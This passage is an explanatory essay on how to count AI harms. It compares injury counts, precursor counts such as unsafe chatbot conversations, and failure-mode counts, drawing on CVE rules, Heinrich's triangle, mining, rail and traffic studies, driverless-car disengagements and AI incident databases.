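| 20% | 10 | 2 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 |
| Close to zero | 890 | Close to 0 |

An analyst who requires at least a 10% chance of injury would count 10 precursors. For the same chatbot, a 1% threshold would give 110 and a 0.1% threshold would give 1,110. If the rule requires only that harm was "plausible", a company can choose whichever number it prefers.

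Companies have used vague rules in this way before. Wei and Heim describe how American car makers denied that the problems under investigation concerned safety when their duties to hand over documents about safety defects were unclear. One later recalled its cars for the same problems. A very low threshold has a different drawback, because it can make useful reports hard to find among trivial ones.

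The NRC has a way to make the threshold matter less. When something goes wrong at a plant, its staff estimate the conditional core damage probability, the chance that the event would have led to core damage. They use this estimate to help decide how large an inspection team to send, and an annual programme ranks actual events and degraded equipment as accident precursors. Doing the same for the chatbot would mean adding up each conversation's chance of injury instead of counting conversations. Lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the count by ten but raises the sum only from 3 expected injuries to 4.

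This works for reactors because engineers have records of component failures and models of how safety systems back each other up. A chatbot developer would need a comparable model of what users do after reading a reply, but developers usually can't see what users do.

### Written criteria for severity and likelihood

Supporters of precursor counts reply that analysts don't need exact probabilities if they write down their criteria for severity and likelihood in advance. Asgari and colleagues adapted theirs from the assessment of medical devices, and they determine an error's risk by combining its ratings on two scales. On the five-level scale of consequences, an error that could cause a single brief, minor injury is "minor", one that could kill one patient is "major", and one that could kill several is "catastrophic". The likelihood scale runs from "very low", for errors in under 1% of notes,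 to "very high", for errors in over 90%.

These rules limit discretion, since a company can't call a potentially fatal error minor. But the likelihood scale measures how often an error appears in the notes and leaves out how often such an error would injure a patient, which requires a judgement about what would have happened. The bands are also so wide that an error in 3 of 25 notes and an error in 14 of 25 both have "medium" likelihood.

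Wu and colleagues offer better evidence that experts can apply written criteria consistently. The three physicians rated how appropriate each action was on a nine-point scale, and their scores fell within a three-point range for 95.5% of the clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions. This is a loose standard of agreement. For an action that a doctor should take, a score of 7 means that omitting it risks mild harm, 8 means moderate harm and 9 means severe harm. Three physicians could therefore choose three different severities and still count as agreeing.

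Wu and colleagues therefore call an error severe only if all three physicians do, and otherwise lower its severity by one level. The choice of voting rule can change the count substantially. If three raters independently judged borderline errors that half of all physicians would call severe, requiring all three to agree would classify 12.5% of the errors as severe, a majority rule 50%, and accepting any single vote 87.5%. The strict rule prevents one alarmist rater from inflating the count, but the same physicians could have produced a figure higher than 24.6% under another reasonable rule.

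Published criteria let outsiders see which rule produced the figure, which partly answers the complaint that developers can quietly change what counts as an unsafe reply. Wu and colleagues released their code and 30% of the cases with the scoring guides, but kept the other 70% private so that developers could not train their models on the answers. Outsiders can therefore apply a different threshold to the public cases, but can't recalculate the headline rates.

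## The case for counting failure modes

Software repeats the same mistake wherever it runs. If a human driver tends to miss red lights in low sun, only that driver has the problem, but a blind spot in a driverless car's software exists in every car that uses it. Each car can have any number of near misses and cause any number of injuries until a single update fixes the flaw in all of them. People who favour counting failure modes therefore think developers should find, record and fix the flaw, and treat its effects as repeats of one problem.

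A count of failure modes also doesn't grow with use. If the invented chatbot had twice as many users with the same habits, we would expect about 8 injuries and 10,000 unsafe replies a month, but it would still have 3 failure modes. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, point out that when millions of people use a chatbot, even a small chance of a false answer can affect thousands of them. In the database, a "variant" is an incident that repeats a known one with the same cause. An engineer who wants to prevent more false answers needs to know what causes them.

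### One number per vulnerability

Computer security already works this way. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list is a public catalogue that gives each software vulnerability one number, whether attackers exploit it a million times or never. Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026) reports that more than 530 organisations can issue the numbers. They therefore need shared rules for deciding what counts as one vulnerability.

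The main test in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) is whether two flaws are "Independently Fixable". An older version, MITRE's *CVE Counting Rules*, explains the idea more fully. Two bugs are separate if a programmer could fix one and leave the other in place, even if the company decides to fix both at once. If one error occurs only when another does, the issuer should treat them as a single vulnerability. Ten products get one CVE number if they are vulnerable because they share the same code, but should get ten if they have similar flaws in separately written code. By the same logic, a flaw in a language model would get one number even if hundreds of companies had built products on that model.

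Vehicle recalls also address a defect rather than a crash total. If a brake fault in 50,000 cars has caused 12 crashes, the manufacturer issues one recall for all 50,000 cars. The manufacturer or regulator may have discovered the fault through the crashes, but repairing only the cars that crashed would leave nearly all of the danger in place.

Researchers have tried to extend the CVE approach to AI. Spring and Householder (2021), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, examined what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed a separate list of "Common Flaws and Exposures" and defined a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the design. *Building Trust* (2024) proposed that a neutral body should issue the numbers.

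AI flaws are harder to count than ordinary bugs, because a bug is either in the code or not, while a model may make the same error only some of the time. *Building Trust* therefore requires statistical evidence of a flaw, and *FLARE-AI* (2026) notes that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. Suppose retraining cuts the chance that a chatbot misreads a unit of measurement from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000. This prevents 90% of the errors, but the number of failure modes stays the same unless someone has set an error rate below which the flaw is considered fixed.

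### Sorting AI failures by cause

Outsiders rarely know why an AI system failed. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) introduced the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy to classify causes despite this. The taxonomy has three linked lists: what the system was for, how its developers built it, and what technical fault led to the harm. Possible faults include "concept drift", in which the patterns a model learned no longer hold, and "distributional bias".

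An annotator starts with the system's goal, such as translation, because news reports nearly always reveal it. The annotator then checks which methods systems with the same goal used in earlier incidents, and combines this with technical knowledge to infer the likely method and cause. Annotators mark a label "known" if they are nearly certain of it and "potential" if it is only likely. They also attach the supporting passage from a report and their reasoning, so that others can check the label.

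In the first 41 incidents, 49% of the labels across all three lists were known and 51% were potential. Goals are the easiest to identify, and if every goal was known, only about 39% of the other labels were, so most of the causes may be informed guesses. Annotators also rely on the labels of earlier incidents, so a wrong guess can spread to later ones.

Pittaras and McGregor found an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident. Counting each incident towards only one failure mode would discard most of these causes.

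### A study of 1,331 incidents involving children

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from a public archive called AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Researchers coded each incident for harm to the child, harm to the wider population, and one "primary" failure mode, meaning the mechanism most directly involved in the harm.

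| Group of failure modes | Incidents | Share | Most common failure mode in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people and organisations deploy and govern AI | 779 | 59% | Violation of contextual norms (398) |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
| Technical failure of the model | 196 | 15% | General unreliability (128) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% | Leaks of private information (nearly all) |

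"Violation of contextual norms" means the system did something unsuitable for its setting. For example, Snapchat's chatbot discussed adult topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. A list of technical model failures would cover only about 15% of these incidents, so a CVE-style list for AI would also need to include failures by people and organisations to cover most of them.

The table gives the number of incidents for each failure mode, and the 398 violations of contextual norms are not 398 different flaws. Jiao and colleagues warn that one product can generate many incidents and that the archives may record related events separately.

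The single label also leaves out contributing failures, as three of their cases show:

- Students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of classmates. The label is malicious use. It leaves out the app's lack of any restriction on depicting identifiable children.
- A 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI companion chatbot. The label is overreliance or misleadingly human-like design. It leaves out the lack of any referral to crisis support, and the fact that a minor had access to emotionally intimate conversations.
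- A weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The label is general unreliability. It leaves out the absence of a human check before the armed response.

The three cases add three failure modes to the table, but would add seven if contributing failures counted. The Baltimore case also shows how hard it is to pick the primary failure. The missing human check came after the detector's error and so was closer to the harm, but the coders chose the detector's error. Jiao and colleagues themselves call the error ordinary and say the severity came from the response procedure. A reader of the table would conclude that the detector needed fixing, although having a person look at the image might have kept the police away.

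Two coders separately labelled a sample of 150 incidents to test how consistently they applied the categories. Their agreement on failure modes was 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80, so Jiao and colleagues treat these results as provisional. The coders had most trouble separating violations of contextual norms from breaches of regulation, and improper use from malicious use. Both categories in each pair belong to the same group, so the group totals are probably more reliable than the counts of individual failure modes.

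In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) recorded every failure mode that applied to each of 499 incidents, instead of following the single-label rule. They counted 557 in total, or about 1.1 per incident, far fewer than the 3.78 that Pittaras and McGregor found. The two studies cover different incidents, but they also use different lists of causes and different standards for inferring a cause. The number of failures counted per incident therefore depends partly on the researchers' method, even when they can record more than one.

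### A wrong dose at three levels

A larger problem is that people can describe the same flaw at different levels. Suppose a medical chatbot recommends too much of 12 drugs. For 8 of them it reads micrograms as milligrams, and for the other 4 it reads the patient's weight in pounds as kilograms. Engineers suspect that both errors come from a general weakness with numbers.

| Level of description | What counts as one failure mode | Number |
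|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | A drug with a wrong dose | 12 |
| Misread unit | A unit that the chatbot misreads | 2 |
| Weak handling of numbers | The underlying weakness | 1 |

The chatbot gives the same replies to the same patients in every row, and only the description changes. The count of 3 failure modes in the earlier chatbot example also depends on the level of detail at which its engineers stopped dividing them. If a regulator set a limit on the harm from each failure mode, a company could stay below it by describing one risk as several smaller ones.

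Researchers also choose how finely to divide failures. Li and colleagues derived three failure modes from an earlier taxonomy's category of "implementation failures": hallucination, failure of commonsense reasoning, and failure to comply with contextual norms. This made their list longer without any change in the AI systems. Pittaras and McGregor kept their categories general so that each would apply to many incidents, which made their list shorter.

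### Flaws and injuries

Even if everyone counted failure modes at the same level, the count would not show how often people get hurt. Suppose the earlier chatbot's three failure modes cause 4,900, 90, and 10 of its 5,000 unsafe replies. A developer who fixes the two rarer ones removes two-thirds of the failure modes but only 2% of the unsafe replies, and the number of injuries might not change.

The count also depends on how hard people look. In February 2026 forecasters expected about 43,757 new CVE entries that year. According to Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026), the total was running 46% above that forecast by the end of April, but almost all of the excess came from two organisations and software had not suddenly become less secure. AI may add to the growth. Epoch AI's *Data on Cyber Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a claim by the AI company Anthropic that its Mythos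 Preview model had helped find more than 10,000 serious bugs by late May, though not all of them were public. If developers fix these bugs, software will become safer while the number of recorded flaws goes up.

Security specialists don't treat every entry as equally important either. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adds details such as severity scores to CVE entries. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST now adds these details only to the most critical entries, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). A CVE number helps people discuss and repair the same flaw, but to estimate the damage it does, they need to know how many people use the software and how often attackers exploit the flaw.

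### Choosing the level by the fix

Supporters of failure-mode counts can reply that the level of grouping need not be arbitrary, because engineers can choose the level at which one fix removes the whole group. Correcting the dose of one drug leaves the other 11 wrong. Teaching the chatbot to read micrograms correctly fixes 8 doses at once, but the 4 that depend on weight need a second fix. The chatbot has two failure modes by this rule, and the developer can use that count to see how many fixes remain.

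The rule works best when there is only one sensible fix. The developer could also make the chatbot refuse all questions about doses, which would remove all 12 errors and give a count of one failure mode. Or it could add a separate filter for each drug, which would give a count of 12. To count two, the developer has to rule out fixes that are too broad or that only hide the symptoms. And if retraining the model to handle numbers better corrected both units, the count would fall to one, but nobody would know that until they tried it.

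The CVE rules preserve this discretion. Issuers must use judgement to decide what "Independently Fixable" means and how many vulnerabilities there are, and they can merge or split entries later. But the rules set defaults for doubtful cases. An issuer who can't tell whether two issues are independently fixable should assign one number, while an issuer who can't tell whether two products share the vulnerable code should assign separate numbers. AI developers could adopt similar defaults, which would make their counts more consistent even where the choice of level remained debatable.

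The rule is also hard to apply when a harm needs several causes at once. Li and colleagues describe court cases in which lawyers or litigants filed false, chatbot-generated information. Each case required the chatbot to invent the information and a person to file it without checking, so preventing either failure would have prevented the harm. Li and colleagues record two failure modes. An analyst who groups failures by fix could assign these cases to the chatbot's developer or to the people who filed the documents. Better checking by lawyers would prevent the court cases but wouldn't stop the same chatbot from inventing medical facts, so the groups overlap and an analyst can't simply add their counts. CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Hoffmann and Frase's framework, warns that relying only on model-based measures could neglect failures of human oversight.

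Deliberate misuse is harder still, because there may be no malfunction to fix. The app in Almendralejo did what its makers built it to do, so it had no flaw under the definition in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, which requires behaviour that is unexpected or outside the system's intended purpose. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, which is used to identify technical causes, although the AI Incident Database includes deepfakes and other harms without a technical failure. Misuse is too common to leave out, since it was the most frequent failure mode in the study by Li and colleagues, with 198 of 499 incidents.

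Jiao and colleagues include these cases by making "malicious use" a failure mode, but no single fix would prevent all 228 incidents with that label. A supporter could instead count each missing safeguard, such as the app's failure to check that the people in the photographs had consented. That gives the developer something to fix, but someone has to decide which safeguards an app should have. If the standard is the developer's own policy, an app that sells nude images of real people has no flaw, even though producing the same images would count as a flaw in an image generator that bans them.

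## Whether precursor counts predict injuries

People who count injuries and people who count precursors disagree about a matter of fact: whether fewer precursors mean fewer injuries. A simple formula links the two counts:

injuries = precursors × chance that a precursor ends in injury

If the average chance that a precursor leads to an injury stays the same, halving the precursors halves the injuries. If that chance rises, injuries fall by less, and if it more than doubles, they increase. A developer who halves the number of unsafe conversations can therefore claim to have halved injuries only if the average chance of injury per unsafe conversation has stayed the same.

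That average can change even if no type of conversation becomes more dangerous. Suppose an update to the invented chatbot halves its 2,000 unsafe conversations a month but changes the share at each of the four levels of danger.

| Chance of injury in each conversation | Conversations before | Expected injuries before | Conversations after | Expected injuries after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 16 | 3.2 |
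| 1% | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 800 | 0.8 |
| Close to zero | 890 | Close to 0 | 84 | Close to 0 |
| Total | 2,000 | 4 | 1,000 | 5 |

The update cuts unsafe conversations by 50% but raises expected injuries by 25%. It removes most of the harmless conversations and adds six of the worst, so the average chance of injury per unsafe conversation rises from 0.2% to 0.5%.

A developer who uses the precursor count as a target needs evidence that removing precursors prevents injuries. Showing this is harder than showing that dangerous places have more precursors.

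### Heinrich's triangle

The best-known claim about precursors comes from H. W. Heinrich, who worked in insurance. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and 1 causes a major injury. Safety specialists drew these figures as a triangle, and many concluded that a company could prevent serious injuries by reducing small accidents.

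Wright (2002) points out in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* that this conclusion requires a stable ratio, and that a ratio calculated once describes only the past. Later researchers found different ratios. Bird analysed 1,753,498 accident reports from 297 companies and found 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 incidents with no visible damage for each serious injury. The ratio also depends on the job. Railway maintenance workers, for example, tend to have either a near miss or a fatal accident, with little in between.

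Nobody has been able to check Heinrich's figures. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, reports that he could not find the original research, and that a co-author of a later edition had only the earlier books. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) adds that it is unclear whether the data came from one workplace or a whole industry. Heinrich also changed his description of the 330 accidents without explanation. In the first edition they "all have the same cause", but by the third they were accidents of the same kind involving the same person. The fourth edition mentions a study of over 5,000 cases, but Manuele doubts that such a database existed. By Heinrich's ratio, more than 4,500 of those cases would have been accidents that hurt nobody, and companies rarely kept files on such accidents.

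He also gives the counterexample of a construction worker who steps backwards into an unguarded opening on the tenth floor and falls to his death. If Heinrich's ratio applied to every kind of accident, the worker would have had a 10 in 11 chance of escaping unhurt.

Heinrich used the word "major" for any injury reported to an insurer or to the state, which in practice meant almost anything that needed more than first aid. We can therefore learn very little about deaths from his ratio. Many people who cite it misunderstand the word "major". Manuele, for example, describes a speaker who presented the ratio as 300 unsafe acts, 29 serious injuries and 1 death.

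Trends in injuries give a better test than the ratio itself, and between 1999 and 2003 small injuries were a poor guide to large ones. Manuele cites American workers' compensation claims, which became less frequent over those years. The reduction for claims of $10,000 to $50,000 was only about a third of the reduction for claims under $2,000, and for claims above $50,000 it was about a fifth.

The 1980 edition of Heinrich's book, which his co-authors revised, gives national figures for a longer period. Over 40 years, the accident frequency rate fell by 80%, while the rate of deaths and permanent total disabilities fell by 67%. The book treats this gap as evidence against the triangle, but Wright thinks the figures show that frequency and severity are related. By the formula above, the chance that an accident killed or totally disabled someone rose by 65% (0.33 ÷ 0.20 = 1.65). Someone relying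 on the accident rate would have correctly concluded that deaths and total disabilities were falling, but would have expected their rate to fall to 20% of its starting level, when it fell only to 33%.

In the largest study here, *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. For each type of event, they estimated how much one more event in a given year raised the odds of a fatal accident at the same mine the next year. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

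| One more of these events in a year | Odds ratio for a fatal accident next year | After adjusting for hours worked and the other events |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost days or restricted work | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event with no injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Most of the association disappeared after the adjustment, partly because big mines have more incidents of every kind, including fatal ones. But events that injured nobody still predicted deaths, while the two less serious kinds of injury did not. Ten more no-injury events in a year were associated with about 22% higher odds of a fatal accident the next year (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22).

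This is probably because these events were unusually dangerous. Mines had to report things like unplanned roof falls, workers trapped for at least 30 minutes, and fires that burned for more than 30 minutes after discovery. Manuele, though critical of Heinrich, similarly accepts that frequent accidents may predict severe ones if they involve a lot of energy, as with heavy vehicles or electricity. A precursor count may therefore predict deaths better if it includes only events that could easily have killed someone.

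The results also depend on how researchers group injuries. When Yorio and Moore grouped mines by total working days lost or restricted, those with more than 100 such days had 2.7 times the odds of a fatal accident the next year as mines with none, after adjusting for hours worked. Mines with 16 days or fewer had no higher odds. These results help an inspector decide which mines to visit, but they don't show how many deaths a mine would prevent by having fewer roof falls.

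### Shared causes on the railways

Some supporters of near-miss reporting rely on shared causes instead of a fixed ratio of near misses to accidents. They argue that if the two have the same causes, removing the causes of near misses will also prevent accidents.

Suppose that each event has one cause. If faulty signals cause 30% of near misses but only 10% of injuries, repairing the signals would cut near misses by 30% and injuries by 10%. Repairing any cause would cut both by the same percentage only if near misses and injuries had "the same causes" in the sense that each cause accounted for the same share of both. Events from every cause would then be equally likely to end in injury.

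The figures in the 1980 edition of Heinrich's book fail this test. Electricity accounted for 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but a negligible share of temporary disabilities. Handling materials accounted for 25% of temporary total disabilities but only 6% of deaths and permanent total disabilities.

Wright tested whether minor and serious incidents share causes, using 240 incidents from one British train company: 17 with a death or injury, 25 with damage and 198 near misses. She assigned 750 causes to these incidents from a list of 21, then compared each cause's share at the three levels of severity. Only three differed significantly: training, procedures, and errors from lack of knowledge. She concluded that the data gave "qualified support" to the idea of shared causes. Yorio and Moore cite her work with Tjerk van der Schaaf as evidence that minor and serious events have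 consistent causes. In *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007) studied trains in the Netherlands that passed a signal at danger, and found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses.

The British result, in which 18 out of 21 causes matched, is weaker than it sounds, because a test with only 17 injury incidents can easily miss a real difference. Equipment made up about 5% of the causes in injury incidents and 14% in near misses. Even this nearly threefold gap was not statistically significant, because Wright used a strict threshold to allow for running several tests. If the gap is real, better equipment would reduce near misses by a larger proportion than injuries.

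The incidents were also investigated differently. Formal inquiries examined the most serious ones in depth, while many near misses came from confidential staff reports. Wright found an average of 4.6 causes for each injury incident and 2.9 for each near miss, perhaps only because investigators looked harder after an injury. She compared shares instead of totals to reduce this problem. But the shares could still be biased if, for example, drivers who report their own near misses notice faulty equipment more readily than gaps in their training.

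### Traffic conflicts and hard braking

Traffic researchers have compared precursors with crashes more directly, by checking whether places with more traffic conflicts, in which road users come close to colliding, also have more crashes. *Relationships between traffic conflicts and accidents*, a technical report on 46 intersections in the Kansas City area, uses data from the summer of 1982. Estimates of average accident rates based on certain types of conflict were nearly as accurate as estimates based on past accident records, and just as precise.

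This is good evidence for precursor counts, but the researchers had to calculate separate ratios of accidents to conflicts for different types of collision at each of four types of intersection. They also limited their conclusions to dry roads in the daytime from Monday to Thursday. A ratio from a busy intersection with traffic lights might be wrong for a quiet one without them. Decades later, *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* (2018) still calls estimating crash probability from the frequency and severity of conflicts "not very straightforward".

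Cars and phones now record some precursors automatically. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) used data from Google's Android Auto to measure hard braking on roads in California and Virginia in September 2025, and compared it with about ten years of police-reported crashes. Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many stretches of road as crashes did. At one San Francisco Bay Area freeway merge that had more than 80 crashes in ten years, drivers braked hard over 70 times as often as the average for California freeways.

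In both states, roads with more hard braking had more crashes, even after the researchers adjusted for factors such as road type, ramps and the number of lanes. But the relationship was far from proportional. If a fixed share of hard-braking events ended in a crash, the coefficient linking the logarithms of the two rates would be 1. It was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. Assuming natural logarithms, a road with twice as much hard braking had about 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1% more in California. The true relationship may be stronger, because one month of braking data is a noisy measure of a road's usual conditions, and such noise tends to shrink the coefficient.

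The averages for California also show how much the chance can vary.

| Type of road in California | Hard-braking events per million miles | Crashes per million miles | Hard-braking events per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local roads | 30,000 | 7.54 | About 4,000 |
| Freeways and other controlled-access highways | 3,000 | 5.07 | About 600 |

By these rounded figures, drivers who moved from local roads to freeways would brake hard 90% less often but have only about a third fewer crashes per mile. Li, Shahane and colleagues call hard braking a reliable proxy for crash risk on individual stretches of road. The proxy may be good enough for finding dangerous junctions, but a driverless-car company could not use its braking record to estimate how many crashes it had prevented.

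### Disengagements in California

For years, the most visible precursor count for driverless cars was the number of disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the automated system. Companies testing on California's public roads had to report their disengagements and test mileage to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), so anyone could rank the companies by disengagements per mile.

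*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains why such a ranking is unreliable. Companies choose their own vehicles, routes and testing strategies, so a low rate may only mean that a company tests on easy roads. The reports also left out tests in other states, on private roads and in simulation. Testing and commercial deployment had different reporting rules, and California has since broadened its safety reporting, which makes comparisons over time difficult. The DMV says the reports describe each company's activity and are not direct comparisons between companies.

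The instructions that companies give their test drivers could also change the ranking. In this invented case, two companies each test for 100,000 miles.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the test driver | Take over at the first doubt | Wait until a crash looks likely |
| Disengagements | 100 | 20 |
| Crashes that would have followed without the driver | 1 | 4 |
| Chance that a disengagement prevented a crash | 1% | 20% |

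Company B's disengagement rate is five times lower, but its software would have caused four times as many crashes. Readers can't work out the number of crashes in the third row from the reports, because the driver prevents those crashes by taking over.

### Tests and flagged conversations

The corresponding precursors for a chatbot are failed safety tests and flagged conversations. To find out whether they predict injuries, researchers would need to count both precursors and injuries for the same system. The clinical error studies did not measure injuries to real patients. Jiao and colleagues collected reports of real harm in their study of 1,331 incidents involving children, but did not compare them with the systems' test scores.

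They do describe a way for a flagged-conversation count to miss an injury completely. In the case of the 14-year-old who died after months of talking to a companion chatbot, they point out that no single message needs to cross a safety threshold for the whole relationship to end in harm. A developer that checked each reply separately might have nothing to flag. The formula therefore needs another term:

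injuries = counted precursors × chance that each ends in injury + injuries with no counted precursor

A developer could reduce its flagged conversations to zero without changing the last term. Nuclear analysts had a similar problem when they left fires out of their calculations.

### How companies can lower the counts

A company that publishes a precursor count has a reason to lower it in whatever way is easiest. In the invented chatbot's original month, engineers could halve the count by removing the 890 almost harmless conversations and 110 of those with a 0.1% chance of injury. This would prevent 0.11 injuries a month, or about one every nine months. Removing only the ten most dangerous conversations would prevent two injuries a month but lower the count by just 0.5%. A manager whose bonus depends on the count would choose the first plan and could report the results truthfully.

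A company can also lower the count without changing the chatbot. If its classifier catches 80% of the 2,000 unsafe conversations, the company reports 1,600. If it makes the classifier less sensitive and catches only 60%, it reports 1,200. Similarly, a driverless-car company can lower its number of disengagements by telling test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which could make the tests more dangerous.

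Supporters of precursor counts reply that companies can game injury counts too. Oil industry safety statistics separate "lost time injuries" from "restricted work cases", in which an injured employee does a different job the next day instead of missing work. An employer can therefore keep an injury out of the first category by reassigning the employee. Wright cites the researcher Groeneweg, who found that oil companies used different criteria for both categories and that restricted work cases were mainly operational decisions. A chatbot company can keep its injury count low even more easily, by never asking users whether they were harmed.

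The reply is right that both counts can be manipulated. But police and hospitals keep their own records of serious road crashes, so Waymo could not hide one just by changing its software. Few injuries from chatbots leave such a clear record.

Outsiders also have trouble checking precursor counts. Lin and colleagues note that the company running an AI system often has the most complete records and an interest in the result. They don't reject companies' own evaluations, since an outsider may be unable to do the analysis without the company's data. But they ask companies to disclose their definitions and methods, and want independent researchers to repeat the work where possible.

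For a chatbot, an auditor could apply a fixed definition to a random sample of all conversations, including those the classifier did not flag. This would expose a less sensitive classifier, but not a company that removed only the harmless conversations, because its count would really have fallen. Detecting that requires measuring injuries as well.

### A trial for chatbots

A randomised trial could test whether a precursor count, such as the number of unsafe conversations, predicts injuries. Suppose a company has an update that halves unsafe conversations, under a definition fixed in advance. It gives the update to a random half of its users and delays it for the rest. Independent researchers who don't know which users had the update then ask people in both groups about injuries and, with permission, check their medical records. If the updated group has half as many injuries as the other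 group, the chance of injury per unsafe conversation is unchanged. If the two groups have similar numbers of injuries, the fall in unsafe conversations overstated the update's effect on injuries.

The trial would have to be large. With a significance level of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting a true halving, a standard approximation for comparing two rates gives:

injuries needed in the group without the update ≈ 3 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln 2)² ≈ 49

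The invented chatbot injures 20 users per million each month, so each group would need about 2.5 million users for a month. A study of a chatbot with 5 million users could finish in a month, but the invented chatbot has only 200,000, so its study would take about two years. If the researchers found only one injury in ten, they would need ten times as many users or months. They would also need about three times as many to distinguish a 50% drop in injuries from a 25% drop.

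The largest companies are in the best position to run such a trial, because delaying a safety update for a month is easier to justify than delaying it for two years. They would have to repeat it with several updates, because an update could lower the count by the same amount whether it removed dangerous conversations or harmless ones. The researchers should also question users who had no unsafe conversations, since injuries among them could reveal harms that the precursor count misses. They would still miss people who never used the system, such as the girls in Almendralejo whose classmates made fake nude images of them.

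## When many harms count as one incident

The estimate that a chatbot trial needs 49 injuries assumes that the injuries happen independently. This assumption can easily fail for AI systems, because one fault can hurt many people. If a faulty update injures 100 users, an analyst could record 100 incidents or one. Sidhu and colleagues list this choice among the open problems in AI incident reporting, along with deciding when an incident begins and ends. The choice changes the harm rate and can make it look more certain than it is.

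### Harms that are hard to separate

Editors at the AI Incident Database have faced this problem for years. Some harms have no clear start or end, some repeat across many people, and some spread over a whole society.

Paeth and colleagues cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use. The end of the harm is also unclear, since the accusations left families with severe financial burdens and many of their children went into foster care. The scandal was so large that the Dutch government resigned. An editor could record all of this as one incident or create a separate incident for each family. Separate entries for just 1,460 families would have doubled the database's 2026 total.

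Disinformation campaigns also run for long periods and change over time. The database has single entries for whole campaigns, including Russia's use of AI to weaken Western support for Ukraine. But it has a separate entry for one deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, because there was enough reporting on that case alone. The number of entries therefore depends partly on how journalists cover a campaign.

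The database doesn't always list car crashes separately. One entry covers a pile-up in a tunnel after a Tesla braked suddenly, and another covers a federal investigation into more than a dozen fatal Tesla crashes. Reports often group such crashes without enough technical detail to tell them apart. Counting entries therefore gives the pile-up the same weight as all the fatal crashes under investigation combined.

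When an AI system harms a society, there may be no individual victims to count. For example, YouTube's recommendation system allegedly showed more election-fraud content to users who already doubted the result of an election. This may have damaged political debate, but it is unclear whether it directly harmed any one viewer. The editors record such cases, but Paeth and colleagues think these cases are perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare.

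*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "standing conditions" for low-level harms that affect large populations continuously, such as psychological harm from talking to chatbots. These harms have already happened, so they aren't hazards in the OECD's sense, but they have no distinct beginning or end. Companies would have to report such a harm permanently if a regulator required a report whenever it was present, and would never have to report it if the regulator required a distinct event.

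### Rules for grouping harms

Suppose an update makes a medical chatbot misread units. Over two months, 100 people take a wrong dose and fall ill. Newspapers cover the story in three bursts, weeks apart: the first illnesses, the withdrawal of the update, and a lawsuit. Common rules for grouping harms give very different counts.

| Rule | Count |
|---|---|
| One incident for each person harmed | 100 incidents |
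| One incident for each cluster of news reports | About 3 incidents |
| One incident for each harmful event or continuous episode | 1 or 100 incidents |
| One incident, with repeats recorded as variants | 1 incident and 99 variants |

The OECD's monitor groups news reports and tends to treat later coverage as a new event, so these three bursts could be counted as three incidents. If no newspaper reported the illnesses, the count would be zero.

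The AI Incident Database treats one harmful event or continuous episode as one incident and records later lawsuits or investigations under the original entry. This rule works well for lawsuits but leaves open when repeated harms form one episode. Editors could disagree about whether two months of wrong doses are a single episode or 100 separate events.

McGregor and colleagues proposed variants to deal with such repeats. A variant must share its causes with a known incident, produce similar harms and involve the same AI systems. In their example, if facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints repeatedly misidentified Palestinians, each later misidentification would be a variant of the first. Editors could cite a variant by appending a number to the original incident's, so the third variant of incident 50 would be 50.3.

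This saves the editors the work of investigating and classifying every case separately. Unlike a CVE number, it also keeps the individual harms in the record. However, an editor has to know what caused a harm to decide whether it is a variant, and news reports often omit the cause.

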